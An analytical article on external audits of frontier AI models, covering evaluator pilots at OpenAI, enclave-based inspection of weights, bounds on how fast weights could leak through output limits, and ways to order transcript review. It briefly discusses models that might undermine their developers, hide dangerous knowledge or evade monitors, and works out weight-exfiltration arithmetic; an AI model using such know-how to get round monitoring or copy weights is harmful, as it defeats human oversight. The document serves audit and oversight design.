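Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. A common format makes it easier to compare reports and to notice when an evaluator leaves out an awkward condition. But an evaluator can enforce such a standard only by turning down work. If it turns down OpenAI, it loses access to some of the most capable models in the world, and OpenAI can invite another evaluator.

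### Appeals

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

This reduces the risk that a middle manager will suppress an important result, because more senior people will read it anyway. It is also the main protection for findings about internal-only models. The decision still stays within OpenAI's organisation. The committee's members have a duty to the foundation, and nobody outside can check how they handled a complaint, although Transluce describes the committee as independent and its members may well side with the evaluators. An outside arbitrator with a security clearance could settle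 disputes about redaction without releasing the disputed text.

### A remark in the canteen

A hypothetical case shows how these terms interact. An engineer who isn't on Apollo's approved list sits beside one of its evaluators at lunch and mentions that the monitoring of an internal model stopped working for two weeks in October. This could be important because Apollo is trying to determine whether models have attempted to undermine their developers during internal use.

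The evaluator has to involve OpenAI before discussing it further. If OpenAI authorises an interview, the engineer speaks on the record and may be more careful. Even if the engineer repeats every word, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because the engineer might have misunderstood a planned upgrade, and a report that repeated the remark could do unjustified damage. Apollo therefore asks for the monitoring logs. If the agreement covers that model and October, the logs should show whether the monitoring failed. OpenAI might then ask Apollo to redact the model's name and the cause of the failure, but readers would still learn that the monitoring had failed.

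If the logs fall outside the agreed scope, OpenAI can decline to provide them and decline to attest to the engineer's account. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but not that the monitoring failed. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether the monitoring had failed for two weeks or the engineer was mistaken. The terms on contact, scope and publication would each have worked as intended, but together they would have kept the public from learning a fact that contained no trade secret.

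### The dispute over employee-like access

Few people outside OpenAI think the pilots fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step but said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

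The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge, and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching, during his last week, as outside evaluators negotiated over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why there were any negotiations after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three have reason to be critical of their former employer, but the published terms support them on this point.

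OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention the September pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That is true by the standards of 2025, when most outside evaluators received an API login and perhaps some test results. A company trying out a new arrangement has good reason to start with short projects, provided it does expand them.

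On 4 December, TechCrunch reported a public argument about how much access Apollo was getting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking. Infobae notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

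Both accounts may be accurate. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and its first report will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers. One very large training run could provide useful evidence on that, at least for one model. The second report will cover OpenAI's tests, how it uses its models internally, and whether monitors would detect the relevant reasoning. Records from a single training run would contain little evidence of how staff use finished models. Apollo may still get what it needs if Chen was describing only the start of the pilot, but if OpenAI intends to offer nothing more, Apollo can't properly assess at least one of the four claims in the agreement.

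Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo has kept the right to explain why if that happens, so readers would at least not mistake an inconclusive report for a favourable one.

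## Examining weights without handing over a copy

As far as the public knows, none of these evaluators received a copy of the weights. But tests for hidden abilities often require reading or changing what happens inside the model while it runs. An outsider can run such tests from a secure room, through an interface that accepts only approved analyses, or on hardware that encrypts the work. In each case, the developer can leave the evidence intact for the inspection, then review and limit what the outsider takes away.

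### What a thief could take

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. It recommends keeping few copies, limiting who can reach them and hardening every interface to the model. Letting an evaluator use the developer's copy adds an interface to defend, but it avoids putting a second copy on a university's server, which thieves could also target.

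Hurel and colleagues examine the risks that evaluators introduce. They consulted 39 experts, mostly through three workshops in late 2025, and gave an indicative severity rating to each combination of seven risks and six types of access, which range from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper warns that there may be risks nobody has publicly identified.

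Keeping the weights in place deals well with only some of the seven risks:

| Risk | What might happen | Does it help to keep the weights in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Yes, a great deal |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains an imitation on the model's outputs or internal signals | Only if the developer also limits those |
| Model manipulation | A tester alters a model that other people use | Yes, if the test runs on a separate copy |
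| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A tester learns how to defeat the safeguards | No |
| Accidental exposure | Notes or results end up in the wrong place | For the weights, but not for the notes |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's login | Partly: the thief can use the model but not keep it |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the test ends | Partly, for the same reason |

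### The secure room

Organisations that hold sensitive personal data already let researchers work with it without taking it away. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes platforms where users analyse data under the operator's control, and results can leave only after passing a review called an "airlock".

A frontier developer could set up a similar room, with computers that can reach the model but not the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluations are common in fields such as nuclear power. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Apollo Research would also slow the transfer of data out of such machines to protect the developer's secrets.

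An airlock works only if the reviewer can understand what passes through it. A person can check a two-page summary, but would have little chance of noticing part of the weights hidden in the last decimal places of a file of 50 million activation values.

### A restricted interface

The developer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what kinds of result may leave its servers. The evaluator then sends an analysis to those servers and gets back only results of an agreed form. *INTCC* (2026) describes software that separates a person's workspace from the part that handles sensitive material. The software tracks how sensitive each item is and lets results cross only through approved functions. One function might return a model's average score over at least 100 questions, but none would return a row of weights.

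Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes them harder to steal but slows exploration. An evaluator who notices something odd may need approval for a new function before investigating further. The evaluator also has to trust the developer, because it runs the servers.

### Hardware that proves what it ran

Confidential computing is meant for people who don't trust the owner of the computer they are using. The work happens in an enclave, a protected part of a processor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone who inspected the memory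 would see only encrypted data.

The chip also has to prove which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs these hashes in a report called an attestation. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. They also give the chip a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They send in the questions and the weights only after these checks succeed.

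A hash means little unless somebody knows what software it stands for. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical hash, so that one honest person who got a different result would expose a substitution. The same method can identify the model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave produces

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

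where σ is the signed certificate and the nonce is the random number. Anyone who knows the hash of the right weights can check that those weights ran, without seeing them.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because some of the lowest-level software is secret and only the manufacturer can vouch for it. Trask and colleagues say the guarantees hold if the manufacturer and the cloud provider don't collude, the chip's secrets don't leak and the software has no exploitable flaw. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that the technology is weak against physical attacks, which matters if the developer owns the building where the chip sits. Zero-knowledge proofs could use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a computation was correct, but they are far slower, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving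 Monitoring in AI Governance*.

### One test from start to finish

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines these methods. In its design, the model sits in an enclave, and an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators analytical signals but not the raw parameters. A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has published a similar architecture. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) list the signals it would offer. The hypothetical test that follows uses those signals.

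Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of how to make a class of toxins. An evaluator tests the model on 400 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, and it gets about 25% right, as it would by guessing. The model may lack the knowledge or may have learned not to show it. The ICML paper lists inadequately removed hazardous knowledge among the faults that queries can't reliably detect.

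The evaluator submits the questions, a program to run them and a small probe. The developer supplies the weights and the software that runs the model. If the evaluator needs a stand-in to develop the program, the developer can provide a mock model with the same interface. Both parties check the enclave's attestation before either puts anything secret into it.

Inside, the program asks the model the questions and records its activations. It trains the probe on half the questions to pick the right answer from the activations, then tests it on the rest. A score near 25% would give no sign of hidden knowledge. A score of 70% would suggest the model still represents the answers. However, the questions themselves might give clues, so the evaluator should run the same probe on a model known to lack the knowledge.

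The program can then steer the model by changing its activations during the run, and test whether the model's own answers improve. Input gradients show which words in a question most affect the answer. If the model is built from many specialised subnetworks, called experts, the program can also record which ones process each question.

The evaluator needs only the scores for each layer, the steering results and some statistics about the experts, which might fill a few kilobytes. Before releasing the file, the pipeline could check that it has the agreed format, add its size to a running total and log it. If the evaluator requested every activation, the pipeline could reject the request or count the much larger file against the limit on total output.

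The ICML paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, intended to encourage more developers to take part. It describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for production, but the interface for evaluators is a design that has not yet been built or tested.

### How much can leak

*L3M* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, gives a general mathematical bound on leaks. For any kind of secret K,

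leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K])

where ingress[K] is the amount of K that a program has read, and egress[K] is the amount of data it has sent out after coming into contact with K. The program can't leak more of a secret than it has read, or more than it has sent.

The comparison has to use running totals. Suppose a program reads ten gigabytes of secrets on Monday and sends nothing, then reads nothing on Tuesday and sends ten gigabytes. Taking the minimum of the amounts read and sent separately for each day would give zero both times, although the program could have leaked all ten gigabytes.

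A test generally has to read all the weights, so protection has to come from limiting its output. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. If the pipeline releases at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy the whole model. During a four-month project like Apollo's at OpenAI, at most about 120 gigabytes could leak, or 12% of the weights.

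The bound holds whatever method the thief uses. For example, many layers of a model multiply their input by a large table of weights. A thief who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can work out the table by solving equations. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, this takes 10,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. The pairs fill 400 megabytes at two bytes a number, while the table fills 100. A thief could therefore recover one table in less than a day without requesting a single weight. But the model has the equivalent of 10,000 such tables, so recovering them all this way would take about 4,000 days.

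The bound assumes that the pipeline counts everything that leaves, including error messages and the timing of replies, and that nobody has broken the enclave. The limit also has to cover all evaluators together, because ten colluding evaluators with a gigabyte a day each could assemble a copy in 100 days. A thief may also accept an imperfect copy. If four bits per parameter are enough, the copy is only 500 gigabytes, and a single evaluator could extract it in 500 days. Weights can also leak slowly through a model's ordinary answers, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives limits on how much an attacker could hide in them.

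The calculation also leaves out any harm that doesn't require a copy. A gigabyte of plain English text is roughly 170 million words. A competitor could use that much model output to train an imitation, a risk that Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction. A limit on file size also can't stop evaluators from remembering an unusual training method that takes one sentence to describe.

A strict export limit also slows evaluators down. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token at two bytes each, a gigabyte holds its activations for 50,000 tokens, or 100 transcripts of 500 tokens. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, exporting the same data for 3,000 transcripts would take a month. If the evaluator could run a finished probe inside the enclave and export only a four-byte result for each transcript, all 3,000 results would fit in 12 kilobytes. The interface should therefore let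 evaluators do as much of the analysis as possible inside the enclave, even though more of their code would then need approval.

### Hiding the questions as well

The evaluator may also need to keep its test questions secret from the developer, but an ordinary API delivers them in plain text. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that had seen the questions could train the model to hide its abilities on those tasks.

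It helps if the developer promises not to store the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer keeps that promise. According to Trask and colleagues, an earlier study of 31 models found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of them.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses "mutual privacy" to mean protecting both sides' secrets, and argues that existing methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. An evaluator can keep its questions secret by taking a copy of the model instead of sending the questions to the developer. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, an American government programme, tests volunteers' models on unseen data in its own sequestered environment. But few developers would hand over their best weights for this. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted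 frontier weights to keep a test secret.

An enclave can hide the developer's weights from the outside examiner and the examiner's questions from the developer. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short, open program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, enter their balances and receive only the answer.

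Testing a model is harder because the code can be secret too. The developer's code may reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores answers. Neither side would want to approve a program it can't read, since the program might send that side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. Software checks the hidden code against the list, and the enclave runs the program only after both sides approve it and agree who will receive the result.

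### What the pilots showed

These methods are still rarely used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing secure auditing infrastructure falls short of what is possible.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first pilot, which the nonprofit ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither Anthropic nor the institute put real secrets at risk. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public, and the institute provided the test code, which they ran on five rows from a public set of biology questions. According to MINT Research, moving the files into the enclave and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says the exercise showed that a government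 body and a company could each approve or refuse every computation.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and the auditing institute AVERI tried the method with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a private test. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The model ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with one NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

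Google DeepMind (2026) called this the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The pilot showed that two organisations could bring real secrets to the same machine and get a result. The public did not learn whether the model is safe, because AVERI, which took no payment, reported its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score. Flash-Lite had been on sale for over a year and was the cheapest model in its family, so the pilot is weak evidence of how willing Google would be to do the same with an unreleased flagship.

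The prompts were less private than the design promises. The team found it too hard to run Gemini without some of Google's proprietary functions, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave and get an identical result, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, which in this case was also the model's developer. According to MINT Research, Google's researchers wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but AVERI had to trust Google for part of that guarantee. AVERI knew about the uninspected code when it accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, disclose all of these limits and plan to address them.

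They also report that legal agreements and code review, rather than slow hardware, are now the main obstacle to such tests. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's earlier measurements.

AVERI and the Singapore institute used only prompts and answers, so their tests don't show how well an enclave works with deeper access. Pour Demain tested this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors and a tool that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the tool was running. The tool makes the main processor send instructions to the graphics processors one at a time, and each message between them must pass through the encrypted link.

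A slowdown of a third is tolerable for most evaluations. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the platform used in the test, but they explain the cause of the slowdown in some detail and think better software could reduce it. The test showed that the tool works in an enclave, but because anyone can download GLM-5.1, it did not show that a developer would trust the tool with secret weights. The largest models also need many linked machines, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* account describes confidential computing as not yet practical for frontier models of several terabytes.

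### The wrong model and the readable answer

An enclave can prove which file ran, but not that the developer supplied the model it deploys. If the developer supplies a checkpoint with extra safety training, the signed hash will correctly identify that checkpoint. To show that customers use the tested model, the developer would have to run their requests in enclaves too, and the hashes would have to match.

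*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of such a system. The enclave runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public registry where users can check that they are using the audited model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could prove that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training.

But developers update their models often, and the hash changes completely whether an update is harmless or dangerous. Compressing the weights to save money also changes it. The hash doesn't cover the classifiers or the system prompt, so the enclave would have to measure those separately. A matching hash proves only that a particular request went to the audited model, so the developer's staff could still be using an untested model on ordinary servers.

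Encryption also can't hide a model's answers from the people who have to read them. In the pilot with Google, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers to prompts about weapons. The enclave could only keep those answers from thieves on the network. Any reasonable output limit would still let through a recipe or a working jailbreak, because both are short.

An AI model could do some of the reading instead. The LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a working tool that runs an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it carries out mutually agreed commands on private data. A developer and an evaluator could have it count the transcripts in which the tested model gave a correct weapons protocol and the classifier didn't react, and release only the number. The evaluator would then depend on the model reading the transcripts correctly,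 and METR's agents made mistakes when they read the Hugging Face transcripts. To find out how often the model was wrong, a person would have to read some of the transcripts, including dangerous ones.

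## Other ways to order the review

If people have to read dangerous transcripts, there are at least four ways to order the review besides having the developer or an outside evaluator go first. Most people in the debate assume those are the only two options.

Suppose a developer holds 10,000 test transcripts, needs 30 business days to screen them, and plans to launch the model in 40. Under developer-first review, the evaluators would get the last ten days, half the time that AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs. The alternatives divide the time and the trust differently:

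| Order | How it works | Who sees unscreened records | When evaluators can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with a deadline | The developer has a fixed time to screen, here ten days, and evaluators then read everything else as it stands | Evaluators, for whatever the developer didn't reach in time | Day 11 |
| Simultaneous access | Evaluators and the developer's staff open the records together | Evaluators | Day 1 |
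| Neutral screening | A body that works for neither side decides what to remove | The neutral body | When it finishes |
| Sealed records | The developer screens as usual, but an evaluator can draw random records from a sealed, complete copy | An evaluator, for the sample only | Day 31 |

### Notice with a deadline

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the vendor before the public, so that attackers don't hear of it before there is a fix. They disagree about who should decide when to publish the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, explains that its researchers let vendors set the timing for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

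The team now gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, though it may allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix in that time. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only ten cases. This seems much better than the earlier decade's record, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from neglecting other researchers' reports. Google misses deadlines too, and five of the six overdue flaws listed on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page on 3 November 2026 were in its Android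 software or Pixel phones.

A developer with ten days to screen 10,000 transcripts would presumably start with the most hazardous ones. When the ten days ended, evaluators could read the rest unscreened on the developer's premises. The deadline would apply only to screening before this private inspection, so the developer could still review the evaluators' report before publication.

Project Zero's rule for disputed flaws might also be useful. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team stops treating it as a security problem and publishes the details. The team says vendors have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. Similarly, evaluators could be entitled to read any passage the developer gives no reason to keep secret.

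But a software researcher already knows about the flaw when the disclosure period starts, and can publish it whatever the vendor does. An evaluator who is waiting for transcripts can only report that they haven't arrived, so a deadline for access needs to be backed by a contract or a law.

The comparison is also poor for hazards that nobody can fix. Project Zero thinks it can publish unfixed flaws without helping attackers much, because it usually reveals only one part of an attack and the rest takes considerable skill. A transcript with a complete protocol for growing a virus could be much more useful to an attacker, and would be just as dangerous after a 90-day deadline as before it.

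In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial that evaluators could copy more easily. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). An evaluator could likewise announce that it had asked for a model's test records and give the developer's deadline. Transluce may report OpenAI's refusals at the end of its pilot, but an early announcement would put pressure on a developer while it still had time to change its mind. If the model were secret, the announcement would have to leave out its name.

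### Simultaneous access

If evaluators and the developer's staff open the records on the same day, the evaluators don't have to wait for screening or wonder what the developer has removed. The closest precedent is a report of an AI flaw that goes to several organisations at once. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a website where a researcher fills in one form and can send it to many developers, security agencies and databases. They built it because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others, and they found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors.

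Project Zero's experience is a reason for caution about simultaneous access. By default, the team refuses to share its reports with third parties, even organisations that a flaw affects. When vendors shared reports in confidence before publication, it saw a higher risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The team gives no figures, and sharing a report among many companies is riskier than letting a few evaluators read it on the developer's computers. Still, its concerns come from practice, which makes them harder for supporters of simultaneous access to dismiss as hypothetical.

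A flaw report is also short, and its writer knows what is in it, whereas 10,000 unread transcripts might contain a user's medical history or images that are illegal to possess without anyone knowing. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material and, if it does, directs the person to the authorities instead of accepting the report. A developer could similarly filter the transcripts for a few categories agreed in advance, before anybody reads them. This would still be a small amount of screening, but evaluators could test the filter and check its rules.

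The developer would also lose the chance to start fixing problems before outsiders see them. An agreement could let it delay access for a few days in an emergency, provided it told the evaluators at once that it was doing so.

### Neutral screening

In October 2011, two groups of scientists submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about H5N1 bird flu viruses they had modified in the laboratory. The modified viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other.

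The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, examined both papers. In December it recommended withholding key details because it feared that someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, published by CIDRAP, a centre for research on infectious disease. The researchers then revised their papers and supplied more data.

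The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and changed its position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision.

CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the board still thought the papers could help an attacker, but said the additional information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation". Some of this information came from outside the papers, including unpublished data on the spread of disease, the views of influenza experts and security information, according to the government's account reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012).

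Kawaoka believed the board had come to understand better what the work meant for public health. He told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that his group had been able to explain how few mutations a key protein in circulating viruses would need to support airborne spread in ferrets. That finding is worrying and would interest an attacker, but it is also a good reason to tell the people who watch for new strains. A screener who looks only for hazards might cut the passage without considering what defenders would lose.

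The board's change of position shows that a neutral screener should be able to reopen a decision. It doesn't show that the board was wrong in December, because the board had different papers and more evidence in March. The six votes against Fouchier's paper also show that neutral experts can disagree about the same text after careful study.

The board's task differed from screening for evaluators because it was deciding what the public should read. Its members saw the unredacted papers. Any neutral screening likewise gives some outsiders access before the evaluators, so the developer has to trust the screeners with everything. The H5N1 researchers also wanted to publish and worked hard to persuade the board, whereas a developer might be happy for a neutral body to withhold its transcripts. The evaluators couldn't argue effectively for passages they hadn't read.

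The board's role was also only advisory. Its recommendations went to the director of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, and to the health secretary, according to the board's press statement (NSABB, 2012). A neutral body for AI would need the power to make binding decisions, or a developer could ignore it.

Scale is probably the biggest problem. The board had only two papers to review, and its second decision came more than five months after they were submitted, which is longer than Apollo's entire project at OpenAI. Reading 10,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Ten people would need a little over six weeks, or about 31 of the 40 days before the launch, so the evaluators would gain hardly any time over developer-first review. Some agent transcripts are also far too long to read in 15 minutes.

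A neutral body might work better as a referee. The developer would screen the records, and the evaluators would contest the cuts that seemed to matter. The body would read only the contested passages, and could settle 40 disputed cuts in days. The evaluators would need a list of all the cuts to know what to contest.

### Sealed records and random samples

A developer could also screen the records first if an evaluator could later check what it had done. Before anyone removes anything, the developer's software would copy every record into an archive that staff can't alter. The developer would then screen a working copy. An evaluator would pick records at random, read the archived originals on the developer's premises, and compare them with the screened versions.

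Weapons inspectors face a similar conflict when a site may contain both evidence and legitimate secrets. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site there. The convention's managed access rules let the inspected state cover sensitive items, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. For example, it might cover a machine but let inspectors test what comes out of it.

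The same duty would suit a developer. If it withheld a transcript because of a hazardous protocol, it would have to give the evaluator another way to check the claim that the transcript supported. It could ask a virologist trusted by both sides to read the protocol, or let the evaluator draw a sample of withheld transcripts.

Inspectors can see that something is under a cover, but an evaluator can't see a file that nobody has listed. Inspectors also know roughly what they are looking for, while evaluators often want to find behaviour that nobody has described yet. The inspected state is bound by a treaty, whereas an evaluator usually has only a contract that the developer helped to write. Managed access has also rarely been tested in real disputes, because no state requested a challenge inspection for decades after the treaty took effect in 1997.

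The case for random sampling is stronger because its chance of catching wrongly withheld transcripts can be calculated. Suppose the developer wrongly withheld 5% of the 10,000 transcripts, or 500. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%. More than 99% of the archive would stay sealed. The size of the archive hardly matters. A sample of 60 would work about as well on the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, if the developer had wrongly withheld the same share.

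The method is much worse at detecting small omissions. If the developer wrongly withheld 1% of the transcripts, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only 45% of the time, and the evaluator would need 299 transcripts for a 95% chance. If the developer hid a single damning transcript, a sample of 60 would find it 0.6% of the time. A clean sample is good evidence against careless or wholesale withholding, but almost no evidence that the developer hasn't hidden one incident.

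An evaluator with a list of the withheld transcripts can search more efficiently. Suppose the developer lists 1,000 transcripts, 500 of which should have been released. Five random picks from the list would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of those 500. The evaluator should still sample the whole archive, since the developer might have withheld transcripts without listing them.

The evaluator also has to recognise a wrongful cut, and honest reviewers often disagree about borderline passages. If the evaluator would notice only 70% of the wrongly withheld transcripts in the sample, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 88%, and the sample must grow to 85 transcripts to restore the 95% chance. The two sides should agree beforehand what counts as wrongful and what happens if the evaluator finds a case. They could agree to a larger sample, and then to full access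 if the problem turned out to be common.

All these figures depend on the sealed archive being complete. The developer could give an outsider the archive's hash, which would let the outsider detect any later change, but not whether a record had been left out. When Anthropic first searched its transcripts in July 2026, it missed the set that contained its fourth incident, so an evaluator sampling only the transcripts in that search could not have found the incident.

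To test whether the archive is complete, the evaluator needs a second source that it ought to match. This could be a count of the test runs that the developer's servers started, or a record of the developer's payments to outside testing firms. METR checked the agents' messages in the Hugging Face investigation this way. The method works best if the second source comes from a system that the people in charge of the archive can't edit.

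### Researchers without a contract

None of these arrangements would give independent researchers without a contract access to internal records or unreleased models. When these researchers test public products, they see the resulting red-team data before the developer does. The developer's power over them comes mainly from its terms of service, which often forbid such tests and let it close accounts or take legal action.

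*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It describes researchers who might choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem was.

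The paper proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbour, or promises to protect people who follow agreed rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue over good-faith research that followed a policy on reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep developers from favouring friendly researchers, universities or nonprofits could decide who qualified, or suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process.

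More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposed safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model behaviour in response to an early draft, and that Anthropic later began paying for reports of certain jailbreaks. But none of the seven developers the paper examined offered comprehensive protection, and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Even the proposed safe harbour would cover only researchers who followed the developer's disclosure policy, so the developer would keep some control over when they could publish.

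HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any frontier developer that has adopted it.

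CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to reveal that a flaw exists without notice from the company. A researcher who copied Project Zero's early announcements could therefore break the rules.

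OpenAI has widened the range of findings it pays for, but not to the most sensitive ones. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety programme that rewards reports of problems such as text that hijacks another person's AI agent at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to occasional private programmes. To join its programme on biological risks, researchers must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. This is sensible for jailbreaks that get a model to answer weapons questions, but it puts independent researchers under much the same confidentiality as contracted evaluators.

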